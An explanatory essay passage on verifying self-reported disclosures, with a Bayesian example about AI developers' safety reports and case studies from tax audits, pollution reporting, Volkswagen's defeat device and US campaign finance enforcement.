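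The value of a report to its reader depends on who else would have made the same claim. Suppose there are 100 firms, of which 80 have safe models and 20 have unsafe ones, and that a reader knows these totals but can't tell the firms apart. By Bayes' rule, which gives the right way to revise a probability in the light of new evidence, the chance that a firm is safe given that it says so is

safe firms that say "safe" ÷ all firms that say "safe"

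If 80 of 100 firms are safe and all 100 report that they are, a reader learns nothing from any of the reports, even though 80 of them are true. Before reading a firm's report, she believed there was an 80 per cent chance that the firm was safe, and she should believe the same afterwards.

If the threat of detection stops half of the unsafe firms from saying "safe", 90 firms still say it and 80 of them are telling the truth, so the chance that a firm saying "safe" is safe rises to about 89 per cent. If it stops nine in ten, 82 firms say "safe", only two of them falsely, and the chance is about 98 per cent. The reader also learns which firms did not say "safe", all of which are unsafe in this example.

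The truth-telling condition gives a rough idea of how much detection this would take. Suppose the 20 unsafe firms would gain from $1 million to $20 million by lying, in steps of $1 million, and each would lose $201 million if caught. When p is 5 per cent, a lie costs about $10 million on average, which deters ten of the firms and lets the reader be 89 per cent sure that a firm calling itself safe is safe. When p is 9 per cent, a lie costs about $18 million, which deters eighteen firms and makes her 98 per cent sure. In this example a regulator could leave nine filings in ten unexamined and still make the word "safe" fairly reliable. If the firms had only SB 53's $1 million to lose, a p of 9 per cent would deter none of them.

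Ninety-eight per cent might be good enough for someone choosing a supplier. For a state trying to prevent a catastrophe, the remaining two firms in a hundred may matter most, and they also have the most to gain from lying.

All these calculations assume that an unsafe firm knows it is unsafe. Allingham and Sandmo's taxpayer knows his income, Townsend's borrower knows his profits, and even the seller whose test was inconclusive knows that he doesn't know. But a frontier developer can be wrong about its own model without realising it. If eight of the 20 unsafe firms sincerely believed their models were safe, they would say so however high the fine and however certain the detection of lies. Even with every deliberate lie deterred, the reader could be only about 91 per cent confident that a firm claiming to be safe was safe. More deterrence would not raise that figure, and it might even lead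 some firms to test less so that they had no bad results to misreport.

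## Independent records and instruments: tax returns and pollution reports

Sandmo's explanation of why most employees don't cheat on their taxes implies that, under the same law and penalties, taxpayers should report their wages more honestly than earnings that nobody else reports. Tax offices can test this because they cross-check millions of returns against second records and can audit a sample to measure the misreporting that remains.

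*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax agency thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them and did not audit the other half.

In Denmark, employers, banks and pension funds send their figures directly to the tax agency, which fills in much of the return before the taxpayer sees it. Auditors found almost no evasion on income that these third parties had reported, but taxpayers had left out roughly two-fifths of the income that no third party reported. The overall evasion rate was still modest because third parties report most Danish income.

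The next year, the agency sent letters to randomly chosen taxpayers from both halves, threatening either a certain audit or a one-in-two chance of one. People who received a letter declared more of the income that only they reported, but the letters had no effect on income that third parties reported. Being audited the year before had the same effect. This fits the deterrence condition well, since the threat could do little to raise the chance of detection for income that the agency already matched.

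Danish auditors could find only evasion that left some trace, so the true gap in evasion between the two kinds of income is probably wider than the one they measured. A cross-check also fails when both parties hide the same fact. If an employer pays a worker in cash and neither reports it, the agency will find no mismatch between their records.

The Internal Revenue Service, the American tax agency, finds a similar pattern. According to its *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024), people misreport about 1 per cent of income when a third party reports it and withholds tax, as with wages. The rate is 6 per cent when third parties report the income in substantial detail but don't withhold tax, and 55 per cent when there is little or no outside reporting, as with a sole trader's profits.

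Withholding leaves an employee little to gain from lying, because the tax is taken before she fills in her return. But the much larger difference in misreporting is between 6 and 55 per cent, where the main change is whether the agency has a second record of the income. The IRS projected that taxpayers failed to pay $696 billion voluntarily and on time for 2022. About a quarter of that, $179 billion, came from income with little or no outside reporting.

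These are the latest American figures, but the misreporting rates come from audits of returns for 2014 to 2016. The IRS assumed that behaviour hadn't changed since then, so the projections can't show whether it has. The 55 per cent is also partly an estimate, because the IRS used a statistical method to add evasion that its auditors had probably missed. Barry Johnson, who was the agency's chief data and analytics officer when it made the 2022 projections, writes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the update due in autumn 2025 is still delayed.

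Some of the 55 per cent may reflect who becomes a sole trader, since people who want to hide income may choose work that lets them do so. The Danish letters help to answer this objection, because the agency chose the recipients at random and the letters changed only how much unmatched income people reported. But neither country tested the effect of third-party reporting by removing it for randomly chosen taxpayers.

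### Misreporting on the unmatched line

Ecuador's tax authority had information from other sources about companies' revenue but not about their costs. It compared this information with the revenue that firms had declared and notified firms whose figures didn't match. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, found that most of these firms didn't respond. The authority had limited means of making firms correct the discrepancies it found.

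The firms that did respond raised their reported revenue, and matched the third-party figure when the notice gave it. But Carrillo and colleagues calculate that they also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue. A firm that conceded $100,000 of missing sales would have claimed about $96,000 of additional costs, increasing its taxable profit by only $4,000. At a tax rate of 25 per cent, it would have owed another $1,000, compared with $25,000 if it had not raised its costs.

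Carrillo and colleagues interpret those added costs as an adjustment to offset the added sales, made on a line of the tax return that the authority was less able to verify. Some of the costs may have been genuine. A shop that hides a sale may also hide what it paid for the goods, so that its books look consistent, and an honest correction would then add both. But the hidden sales are unlikely to have cost almost as much to make as they brought in.

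A tax on profit depends on both revenue and costs, so a regulator that verifies only revenue has not verified taxable profit. Filers can report revenue more accurately but overstate their costs, so the tax hardly changes. An agency that judged the Ecuadorian programme by the accuracy of declared revenue would have called it a success, at least among the firms that replied. The same could happen with a frontier AI disclosure if an official could confirm how many tests a developer ran but not how difficult they were.

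The firms' exact matches suggest a second difficulty. When the authority told a firm how much revenue it had found, the firm also learned how much it needed to admit. A firm that had hidden more could correct that amount and keep hiding the rest. An authority might learn more by asking for an explanation before revealing its evidence, though it would also bother some honest firms whose customers had made mistakes.

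Denmark and Ecuador used similar methods but got different results, probably because third-party reports in Denmark cover most of what a typical taxpayer declares and the tax agency can follow up on a mismatch. Carrillo and colleagues conclude that third-party reporting alone is unlikely to improve tax collection much in low-income economies. They expect it to become more useful as it covers more transactions and authorities get better at checking the lines of a return it misses.

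### Toxic releases

No employer or customer keeps a matching record of pollution, so the nearest equivalent is an instrument that measures what comes out of a chimney or what is in the air nearby.

Under a 1986 law, many industrial plants in the United States must report each year how much of certain toxic chemicals they release. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the reports in the Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created so that people could learn about pollution where they lived and worked. The law doesn't require plants to install instruments to measure these releases. Plants may use reasonable estimates, for instance by multiplying the amount of solvent they bought by the share that normally evaporates, so a report can be wrong even if nobody lied.

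The EPA also measures the concentration of some of these chemicals in the air. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, de Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared the EPA's monitor readings with the plants' filings. Plants had reported large drops in their air emissions, but the monitors did not always show similar reductions.

A mismatch between reported emissions and monitor readings is weaker evidence of misreporting than a mismatch in wages. An employer's report and an employee's return cover the same wages, but a monitor picks up pollution from plants that file reports, plants that don't, traffic and dust. Wind can also carry one plant's emissions away from the monitor and bring in those of another. De Marchi and Hamilton could show that the reported declines were suspect in aggregate, but they couldn't use a distant monitor to prove that a particular plant had misreported.

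They also tested the digits in the filings. In many sets of numbers that range from very small to very large, the first digit is more often a 1 than a 9. The pattern is called Benford's law, and it gives the share of numbers that begin with the digit d as

log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

About 30 per cent of the numbers should start with 1, 18 per cent with 2 and fewer than 5 per cent with 9. For example, emissions growing at a steady rate from 100 kilograms have to double before the first digit changes from 1 to 2, but at 900 kilograms they need to grow by only a ninth before it changes from 9 back to 1. They therefore spend more time on the low digits. People who invent numbers tend not to reproduce this pattern.

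De Marchi and Hamilton reasoned that if the monitors' readings had first digits that became steadily rarer from 1 to 9, the plants' filings should too. The filings for lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals, did not follow this pattern.

A regulator can run a digit test on thousands of filings at almost no cost. But the test can't show which filings are false or whether plants reported too much or too little. Rounding, copying last year's figure or using a crude estimate could also make the digits depart from the expected pattern, and someone who knows the test can invent figures that pass it. The test is useful for choosing which chemicals or industries to inspect, but inspectors then have to find out what happened.

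Later evidence on lead is more encouraging. In *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (2014), Zahran, Iverson and colleagues also used Benford's law, this time to examine reports from before and after a change in regulation. They concluded that the reports had become more accurate, which they called a puzzle. Accuracy can evidently change from year to year, which makes trends in the filings harder to interpret. If plants that used to understate their lead emissions start reporting them honestly, the inventory shows an increase even though the plants emit no more than before.

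### Whether the inventory made plants cleaner

Supporters of the inventory often point out that reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half in a little over a decade. Some companies also made public promises. In 1988, shortly before the first figures came out, Monsanto's chief executive pledged to cut the company's toxic air emissions by 90 per cent.

The trouble is that the plants themselves reported the decline. Publicity gave them a reason to pollute less, but it also gave them a reason to report less, and either response makes the total fall. Several innocent or half-innocent changes do so as well:

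- a plant replaces a crude estimate that was too high with a better one;
- a plant's use of a chemical drops just below the reporting threshold, and all its releases of that chemical disappear from the inventory;
- a plant switches to a chemical that isn't on the list, which may or may not be less harmful.

The switch resembles the Ecuadorian firms' use of unmatched costs, except that a company can make it while reporting every listed chemical truthfully.

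De Marchi and Hamilton's comparison is useful because the plants did not produce the monitor readings. It implies that the inventory's totals overstate the improvement for at least some chemicals, though "not always" matched means that the readings did match some of the reported drops. Where the air did get cleaner, part of the change is probably due to Congress tightening the Clean Air Act in 1990.

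The inventory probably changed conduct, but by less than its totals suggest, and nobody can tell how much less from the filings alone. To find out, researchers would need an outcome that plants don't report, such as air readings or the health of newborns nearby, and a comparison with similar plants or chemicals that the duty did not cover.

### Monitors with a timetable

An independent instrument can also give misleading readings if the people being monitored know when it takes them. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA uses monitors to decide whether an area meets national air-quality standards, and areas that fail can face expensive restrictions. Many monitors for fine particles sample only once every six days, on a schedule the EPA publishes in advance.

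*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to estimate pollution in these areas on every day of the six-day cycle. The air was significantly worse on days when the monitors were off, by an average of under 2 per cent. Weather and traffic have no natural six-day rhythm, so the gap is hard to explain except as a response to the schedule. Pollution dropped briefly on monitored days, especially during high-pollution periods, when a city was at greater risk of breaking the standard.

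Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days. These warnings may ask residents to drive less or firms to postpone dirty work, so Zou thinks local governments helped coordinate the reductions. Industry seems to have contributed too. The areas with the largest gaps were strongly associated with mining and wood product manufacturing, according to a summary by the American Economic Association.

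Even if every reading was correct for the day it was taken, the average would make the air look cleaner than it was. The satellites revealed the difference because they were a second instrument that ran on a different schedule.

Officials who run a pollution monitor can also switch it off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American monitors for signs that readings went missing when high pollution was likely. They found clusters of monitors with this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. The EPA can use the pattern to decide where to ask for maintenance records, though it doesn't prove intent, since instruments also break down.

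A simple rule can remove the incentive to withhold high readings. If too much of a power plant's data is missing, the Acid Rain Program, which limits emissions from these plants, fills the gap with the highest recent value. Zou described the rule in an interview with Resources Radio, a podcast from the research institute Resources for the Future, and called the programme's rate of data compliance very high. Milgrom's sceptical buyer assumes the worst about a silent seller. The regulator has written the same assumption into its rules, so it doesn't have to rely on readers to be suspicious. The rule works because the regulator can tell when a reading should exist.

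### Volkswagen

Instruments measured the emissions of Volkswagen's diesel cars, but the cars passed because the company knew how they would be tested. To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer has to show that its emissions stay within a limit. The standard test runs the car on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised this sequence, turned the emission controls up during the test, and turned them down again on the road.

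Besides submitting their first results, manufacturers had to test cars that customers had been driving. The EPA also tested a few dozen vehicles a year itself, choosing some at random and others because of complaints or odd data. None of these tests revealed a problem with the Volkswagens. Volkswagen did not know which cars the agency would pick at random, but it didn't need to, because every car contained the software, which could detect the test.

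The discovery came from tests commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group that had seen high emissions of nitrogen oxides from diesel cars on European roads. In November 2012 the ICCT asked for proposals to test diesels sold in America. It hoped to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible, according to a timeline by CAFEE (2019), the engine-emissions centre at West Virginia University that did the work. CAFEE had proposed a budget of about $194,000 with several options and received about $69,000, as Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) recall.

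In the spring of 2013, the team tested three cars in the laboratory and on the road. On the road it used a portable emissions measurement system, which travels in the car and analyses the exhaust as it drives. The team chose routes to represent driving conditions around major American cities (Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna, 2014). Traffic, hills and human drivers made these trips very different from the laboratory test sequence. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which made it harder to blame the road or the instruments for the Volkswagens' results.

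The researchers had found a discrepancy but not its cause, since a faulty part or poor design could also have raised the cars' emissions on the road. The team delivered its report to the ICCT in May 2014, and California's air regulator and the EPA began asking Volkswagen for an explanation. The company blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and in December it announced a voluntary recall to fix the cars. California's engineers tested repaired cars and found that emissions were still too high.

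Volkswagen's engineers admitted to California on 3 September 2015 that the company's diesel cars contained a "defeat device", almost 16 months after a university team had finished its report on road tests of the cars. By then regulators had made clear that they would not approve the company's 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation. That threat seems to have mattered at least as much as the road tests, which Volkswagen could dispute for a year, because the company couldn't sell new diesels without a certificate.

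Three weeks after the admission, the EPA told manufacturers that it might run additional tests on their cars to look for defeat devices, but it did not tell them what those tests would be.

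## Campaign finance: what is checked, by whom, and what gets through

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) has enforced US federal campaign finance laws since the mid-1970s. It has to start from what campaigns report about themselves, because no instrument can measure who paid for a campaign the way the EPA could measure a Volkswagen's exhaust without Volkswagen's help. The FEC can check these reports against some other records, but it has far fewer of them than a tax office has.

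Political committees must report. These include candidates' campaigns, party committees and PACs, which are groups that collect money to spend on elections. Super PACs may raise unlimited sums as long as they spend independently of the candidates they support.

### From a donation to a published report

Suppose a woman gives $150 to a candidate for the House of Representatives in March and another $100 in June. After the first gift, the campaign must keep a record of her name and address, as it does for any contribution above $50, but it reports her money only as part of a lump sum. The second gift takes her past $200 for the election cycle, so the campaign must itemise it, listing her name, address, occupation and employer, with the date and amount. The campaign must also itemise its payments to anyone it has paid more than $200.

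House campaigns file a report every quarter in an election year, plus an extra one shortly before any election they contest. In the last weeks before the election, they must report any contribution of $1,000 or more within 48 hours.

Each committee's treasurer signs its reports, certifying that they are true to the best of her knowledge, and keeps the supporting records for three years. She has to look out for signs of illegal contributions, but she doesn't have to trace a donor's money. If a donor won't say where he works, she complies by making "best efforts" to find out. The FEC can pursue her personally if she breaks the law knowingly or recklessly, but otherwise the committee normally pays any penalty.

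The filing software rejects reports in the wrong format, and the FEC quickly publishes the rest online. An analyst reads each report, looking for sums that don't add up, a cash balance that doesn't follow from the previous report, donors who have exceeded the legal limit, and missing details. If she finds a problem, she sends the committee a request for additional information, which the FEC also publishes. The committee has 35 days to answer, and an amended report or a plausible explanation usually ends the matter.

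The FEC sets fines for late or missing reports with a formula based mainly on how late the report is, how much money it covers and whether the committee has been late before. Four commissioners must still vote for the fine. The FEC has six seats, and no party may hold more than three, so neither party can fine anyone alone.

An audit also needs four votes. Staff can recommend one when a committee's reports contain enough errors to exceed the FEC's confidential thresholds. Auditors then compare the reports with bank statements, invoices and donor records. This selection method makes an honest campaign with careless records more likely to be audited than one that files false but consistent reports. The FEC must also audit presidential candidates who accept public money, but the leading candidates have mostly stopped taking it.

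Anyone can also file a sworn complaint, and if four commissioners agree, the FEC can investigate, with subpoenas if necessary.

| Step | Kind of check | What the FEC compares the report with | Four votes needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving the report | Arrival | Its list of committees and deadlines | No |
| Desk review and request for information | Completeness and consistency | The legal requirements, earlier reports and the filer's own explanation | No |
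| Fine for lateness | Arrival | The deadline | Yes |
| Audit for cause | Underlying records | Bank statements, invoices and donor records | Yes |
| Investigation of a complaint | Underlying records, and sometimes a second record | Documents and testimony from the committee and others | Yes |

The table includes no independent measurement of campaign spending, which would require the FEC to count a campaign's rallies and advertisements itself and work out what they cost.

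### Who else has a record

When a PAC gives $5,000 to a candidate, both report the payment, and anyone can compare the two entries in the FEC's database. The websites that process most online donations also report as committees, and they name even donors who gave a few dollars. Readers can therefore trace many small gifts that the candidate's own report includes only in a lump sum.

Television stations keep a public file of the political airtime they sell, with dates and prices, so a misreported large advertising purchase would be easy to detect. Other suppliers have invoices, and the campaign's bank has a record of nearly every payment in or out. But banks and these suppliers don't send their records to the FEC the way employers send wage reports to a tax agency, so the FEC sees them only if it audits or investigates.

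People can object if they find themselves in a report for money they never gave, but few look themselves up, and a campaign that invents donors can choose the names of people who are unlikely to complain. An outsider who can't find a listed donor hasn't proved fraud, because the law lets each committee include up to ten made-up names in a report. Committees use these names to catch companies that copy donor lists for marketing, and they tell the FEC in confidence which ones are false.

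Rival campaigns and journalists read the reports closely, and they have a stronger motive to find a scandal than a government analyst has. They can ask a supposed donor or supplier about an entry, but they can't make anyone answer.

Some facts have no second record that any of these people could find. A straw donor gives money in his own name and is repaid by somebody else, often an employer or a person who has already given the legal maximum. The campaign's report, the donor's cheque and the donor's account all agree. Only the repayment would reveal the true source, and both people who know about it have broken the law.

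A group that doesn't disclose its donors can hide the source of money without anyone lying. A donor gives to a non-profit company, the company gives to a super PAC, and the super PAC truthfully reports the company as its donor. An auditor could confirm every line of the super PAC's report without learning whose money it was. Groups that don't disclose their donors have routed hundreds of millions of dollars into the 2026 elections, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026).

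The FEC once investigated such a group, Freedom Vote. The investigators found that a contributor had described a $500,000 cheque as "an Anonymous donation for the reelection" of a sitting senator. The group's director admitted in a deposition that its main activity in 2016 was trying to influence a Senate race. By then, more than five years had passed since some of the activity, and the commissioners split over whether they could still act. Although the FEC had the power and the evidence, Freedom Vote never had to register as a political committee or disclose its donors, according to CREW, a watchdog organisation that files many complaints with the FEC.

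Small gifts by cash or cheque are the other gap. If a campaign reports $80,000 in unitemised contributions, readers see only the total and have nothing to check it against. An auditor could compare the total with bank deposits, but the campaign may not have the names of donors who gave $50 or less, so she may be unable to confirm those gifts with them.

### George Santos's donors

George Santos won a House seat in New York in November 2022 after filing reports that greatly exaggerated how much money his campaign had raised. He inflated the totals because a national committee of the Republican Party offered money and logistical help to candidates who could raise at least $250,000 from other people in a single quarter, and it relied on FEC data to decide who qualified. Most campaign finance rules anticipate the opposite problem, candidates who hide money.

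The Justice Department's *Congressman George Santos Charged With Conspiracy, Wire Fraud, False Statements* (2023) describes the false entries that prosecutors alleged. Santos and his treasurer, Nancy Marks, listed as donors at least ten of their relatives, who had given nothing and hadn't agreed to be named. They also reported that Santos had lent the campaign $500,000, although he had less than $8,000 in his personal and business accounts at the time. In a separate scheme, Santos charged donors' credit cards without permission and recorded some of the money under other people's names. He tried to charge at least $44,800 to one contributor's cards.

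Marks pleaded guilty in October 2023. Santos pleaded guilty to wire fraud and aggravated identity theft in August 2024, and admitted that he had filed false reports with the FEC. A judge sentenced him to more than seven years in prison, but President Trump commuted the sentence in October 2025.

Nearly every check described above could have caught the false entries. The supposed donors were relatives of the two people who invented the entries, so they were very unlikely to complain. A single bank statement would have disproved the loan, but nobody outside the campaign had a right to see one without a formal investigation. The FEC's analysts wrote to the campaign repeatedly, mostly about contributions over the limit and missing details. They had little reason to question the loan, since a candidate may lend his own campaign any amount and the entry was complete.

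The treasurer's signature was no safeguard either, because she took part in the false reporting. Santos later blamed her, but the House Ethics Committee's investigators found messages in which the two discussed "discrepancies" in the filings. One was an $80,000 loan "which he knew to be fictitious", according to the investigators' report, quoted by Courthouse News. The investigators unanimously found substantial evidence that he had knowingly caused his campaign to file false or incomplete reports, according to the committee's *Statement of the Chairman and Ranking Member of the Committee on Ethics*.

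The campaign reported the $500,000 loan in the spring of 2022, and no official challenged it through the primary and the general election. In September, a local weekly questioned how a man who had recently reported hardly any assets had become so rich. National reporters looked into him only in December, after he had won. They soon noticed that his campaign had listed dozens of expenses of exactly $199.99, when a committee has to keep receipts only for payments above $200. Reporters also found the credit card scheme before prosecutors charged it, according to Talking Points Memo's *Santos Indicted Over Credit Card Scheme That Was First Reported By TPM*.

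In January 2023, after outsiders had filed complaints, the Justice Department asked the FEC to hold off while it pursued its own case. Prosecutors, who could subpoena banks, then established what was false. Marks pleaded guilty about eighteen months after the loan was reported.

Santos's false fundraising figure was more convincing because it appeared in the FEC's database. If he had only told party officials that he was raising plenty of money, they might have asked for proof. They trusted the figure because he had filed it with a federal agency under threat of prosecution, although the agency had checked little beyond the form of the entries. Readers of any official register can make the same mistake of trusting an entry because it was officially filed.

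We can't tell from the Santos case alone how many campaign reports are false. Santos attracted attention because he had also lied about his education, his jobs and his family history. Reporters might never have looked into a candidate with an unremarkable life story and a false loan of typical size.

### A lottery for House members

To learn how common violations are, the FEC would have to audit campaigns that nobody suspects, which it has done once. According to Wood and Grose's *Random Audits and Regulatory Compliance*, the new agency hired auditors from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), who were used to auditing every Senate campaign. There were far too many House campaigns to audit them all, so they used a computer to pick 10 per cent of House seats at random.

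The FEC chose this policy in November 1976 and applied it to the campaigns that had just ended, according to Wood and Grose's *Transparency and the Federal Election Commission*. Fear of a random audit therefore couldn't have improved candidates' behavior during the campaign, though they may have tidied up their final reports. The work was slow, with 83 of the 106 random audits of congressional candidates released in 1978 and the rest by the end of 1979.

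The auditors found violations in 43 per cent of cases. Some were probably beginners' mistakes, since the rules were new, but the violations also included excessive contributions and illegal spending. Nobody has repeated the exercise for House campaigns, so there is no comparable figure for today.

Abby Wood, a law professor, and Christian Grose, a political scientist, used the lottery to test whether voters punish violations. The lottery created an audited group and an unaudited group that should have contained about the same share of violators, but voters could learn about the violators only in the audited group. Simply comparing members who had a scandal with members who didn't would mislead, because those members probably differ in other ways too, such as how hard their opponents looked for damaging information.

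The calculation, in its simplest form, is

effect of exposure = (average vote of audited members − average vote of unaudited members) ÷ share of audited members whose violations came out

In a summary on Good Authority, a website where political scientists write for the public, the two put the effect at a loss of about 5 percentage points in the next general election. If 43 per cent of the audited members were exposed, the audited group would have done only about 2 points worse than the rest. Dividing that difference by the exposed share to get 5 points attributes all of it to the members who had broken the rules.

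This is valid only if an audit did not harm the members it cleared. That assumption may be slightly wrong. The FEC told journalists that the audits were routine but didn't release a list of the members it had drawn, and Wood and Grose think inattentive voters may have taken any audit as a sign of suspicion. Members seem to have worried about this. Audited members, including those with clean audits, made on average one more trip home than unaudited members, and violators made three more. If clean members also lost some votes, the true penalty for a violation was below 5 points.

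The numbers are also small. A tenth of 435 seats is about 44, and 43 per cent of those is about 19 members, some of whom may not have stood again. An estimate from so few people could easily be off by a few points. It also comes from the years just after Watergate, when voters were unusually alert to dirty campaign money. Scott Basinger studied the following four decades, without a lottery to rely on, and found no link between campaign finance scandals and vote share. Wood and Grose suspect that voters would still react, but accept that stronger party loyalty may have weakened the effect.

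Despite these doubts, the study is better evidence than most that verification helps people who read disclosures. The members' original reports were already public, but the audits gave voters information they couldn't get from those reports, and some voters apparently used it.

Members of Congress, who were themselves subject to the random audits, complained about them at oversight hearings. Some of the most senior members had violations of their own. Congress took away the programme's money, so random audits can evidently lose their funding for finding many violations as well as for finding too few. In 1979 Congress also changed the law so that the FEC must find fault with a committee's reports before it can audit them.

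### What a hundred lobbying reports can show

Congress has been more tolerant of random checks on lobbyists. Federal lobbyists must report their clients, income and political contributions, and the GAO, Congress's auditor, has examined a random sample of these reports every year for 19 years.

For GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), auditors interviewed the lobbyists behind 101 quarterly reports and asked them for documents. They estimate that lobbyists could document their income or expenses for 94 per cent of all such reports, and the names of everyone who did the lobbying for 80 per cent. About 22 per cent of the reports may have left out a lobbyist's past government job, which would help readers judge the lobbyist's connections. These estimates have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

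The documents came from the lobbyists, and the law doesn't require them to keep any. A missing document is therefore weak evidence of a false report, and a lobbyist who wanted to mislead could hand over a document that supported his account. The GAO had a better check for political contributions. It compared 160 of the lobbyists' contribution reports with the FEC's data, which come from the campaigns that received the money. It found something missing from 14 of them, and estimates that 7 per cent of all such reports omit at least one contribution.

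All 14 lobbyists amended their reports, though one still left out a contribution. Lobbyists also amended nine of the 101 quarterly reports after the GAO contacted them, three of them before the interview. The errors look more like oversights than lies, and a polite letter was enough to correct most of them.

The GAO doesn't have to look for people who lobby without registering, or check whether lobbyists did more than they reported. It can sample only reports that lobbyists have filed. Some required reports are also late or missing. For the ten years to 2025, Congress's officials referred 12,391 cases of missing reports to federal prosecutors in Washington, and by December 2025 the lobbyists had filed in only about 46 per cent of them. Many of the remaining cases concern people who have since left the firm.

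A sample of about a hundred lobbying reports a year, out of tens of thousands, can hardly deter misreporting, but it gives Congress a rough error rate for several parts of the reports and a way to see whether it changes. The FEC oversees far more money and has no such figure for campaign reports.

### Regimes that audit more widely

New York City's Campaign Finance Board has more reason to check what campaigns report, because it pays out public money based on those reports. The city matches small contributions from residents at eight to one, so an invented $250 donation to a candidate for mayor could bring in $2,000 from taxpayers. A campaign has to send the board documents for each contribution it wants matched, and the board can refuse to pay until it is satisfied. After the election, auditors go through the accounts and can demand money back.

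Checking donations before paying matching funds removes the gain from a clumsy lie, but it works less well against straw donors. A resident who provides a genuine signature and cheque satisfies the documentary rules even if somebody else gave him the cash, and matching funds make recruiting him more profitable.

Arizona shows that a regulator's power can depend on when it acts. Candidates there qualify for public funds by collecting $5 contributions. Investigators are looking into allegations that three candidates faked theirs and obtained a combined $4.7 million, according to Nossaman's *Compliance Notes* (2026). The state's Supreme Court ruled in October 2026 that the commission in charge of the funds can't overturn a candidate's qualification once the Secretary of State has certified it. The court let the investigation continue and left open whether the commission could make the candidates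 repay the money.

California still audits state campaigns at random. Its Fair Political Practices Commission draws the names in public and lists them on its website, so a candidate can show she was picked by chance. Wood and Grose think this probably spares honest candidates some of the suspicion that the FEC's secrecy caused. It may also help explain why the programme survives, although state legislators might dislike audits as much as members of Congress did.

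Mexico went furthest towards measuring campaign spending independently. Under rules adopted in 2014, campaigns enter their transactions in an online accounting system run by the National Electoral Institute, normally within three days. The institute's staff also attend rallies, photograph billboards and monitor advertising, then look for each item in the campaign's accounts. If an item is missing, they add it to the campaign's spending at the highest price in the institute's table of market prices. Like the Acid Rain Program's rule for missing readings, this prevents a campaign from gaining by leaving a visible item out. The institute can also ask suppliers, banks and the tax authority for matching records, and bank secrecy doesn't bind it. The spending total matters because a court can annul a close election if the winner exceeded the limit by more than 5 per cent.

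An inspector at a rally can count the chairs but can't see who paid for them. Mexico's method is therefore better suited to enforcing spending limits than to revealing donors, and even on spending it will miss cash that a party worker hands to a voter in private. American law sets no general limit on campaign spending and focuses much more on who gives. If the FEC copied the Mexican inspections in full, it would learn a lot about spending already documented in invoices and station files, but very little about straw donors.

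### Nineteen months without a quorum

Since the end of April 2025, the FEC has had too few commissioners to take even the steps that American law allows it. One commissioner left for the White House that January, President Trump removed another soon afterwards, and a third departure on 30 April left three members, one short of the four that the law requires. A fourth commissioner left in October. The FEC told a federal court about the shortage in its *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026), after a Democratic super PAC sued it for delay in acting on a complaint.

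Without four members, the commission can't open an investigation, impose a fine, write a rule or issue a formal opinion. In the year before it lost its quorum, it closed 180 cases and imposed about $1 million in civil penalties, CBS News reports. Between May 2025 and early October 2026, it resolved no cases and approved no new penalties. Its backlog grew from 154 cases to 307 in a year.

By early December 2026 the gap had lasted 19 months, the longest in half a century, according to the New York Times as quoted in Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026). In 95 of the pending cases, the five-year period for seeking civil penalties in court has nearly run out, according to UA.News' *US election commission without a quorum for 19 months*, which relays the same reporting. The filers in those cases may avoid the penalties because of the delay.

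Trump nominated two Republicans in February 2026, but in early October the Senate still hadn't held a hearing on either. In *Statement on One Year Without Quorum* (2026), Shana Broussard, one of the two remaining commissioners, both Democrats, urged the Senate to act and wrote that six members would be best "but we'll take four". With exactly four, every decision that needs four votes would have to be unanimous.

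When the FEC can't issue guidance, even honest filers may not know what to report. Mike Thompson, a congressman from California, wrote to the FEC about candidates and PACs that trade on prediction markets, where people bet on events such as elections. He asked if it would consider guidance on whether such trades could count as contributions or expenditures that a committee must report. Broussard replied that the FEC couldn't issue any. A treasurer who wants to file accurately now has to guess, and two careful treasurers may report the same kind of trade differently.

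It is harder to establish whether other filers have become less honest. Adav Noti, a former FEC lawyer, told CBS News that the standstill has led to "more boundary-pushing than we would otherwise see". He now runs a group that brings complaints to the FEC, so he sees many suspected violations and has an interest in stronger enforcement. A conservative group whose complaint is also stalled has expressed similar frustration. But nobody has measured whether the accuracy of reports has changed, which would require checking a sample from before and after the loss of the quorum against bank records.

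Violators can still face prison, because the FEC's loss of a quorum doesn't affect criminal enforcement by the Justice Department, which prosecuted Santos, as Garrett (2025) notes in a briefing for Congress. Prosecutors have to prove that a person broke the law knowingly and willfully, so they tend to take the worst cases. The lack of a quorum matters more for an excessive donation, a vague report or an unregistered group. Even before April 2025 the penalties for these were modest, at a million dollars across 180 cases, or about $5,600 each. By comparison, campaigns and committees now take in an estimated $24 billion over an election cycle.

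### What the reports are good for

Throughout the standstill, the FEC's staff have continued to receive and publish reports and to write to committees about apparent errors. The most serious interruption came eight days before the November 2026 elections, when an attempted hack took the electronic filing system down for two days, just as committees owed their most urgent notices. So the federal system succeeds in getting committees to file, even though the FEC can't currently fine them for being late, perhaps because filing is a habit, rivals would notice a missing report, and a restored commission could still impose the fine.

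This success is limited to committees that register. Freedom Vote never filed the reports that committees file, and until someone complained, the FEC had no deadline for the group that would have shown the reports were missing.

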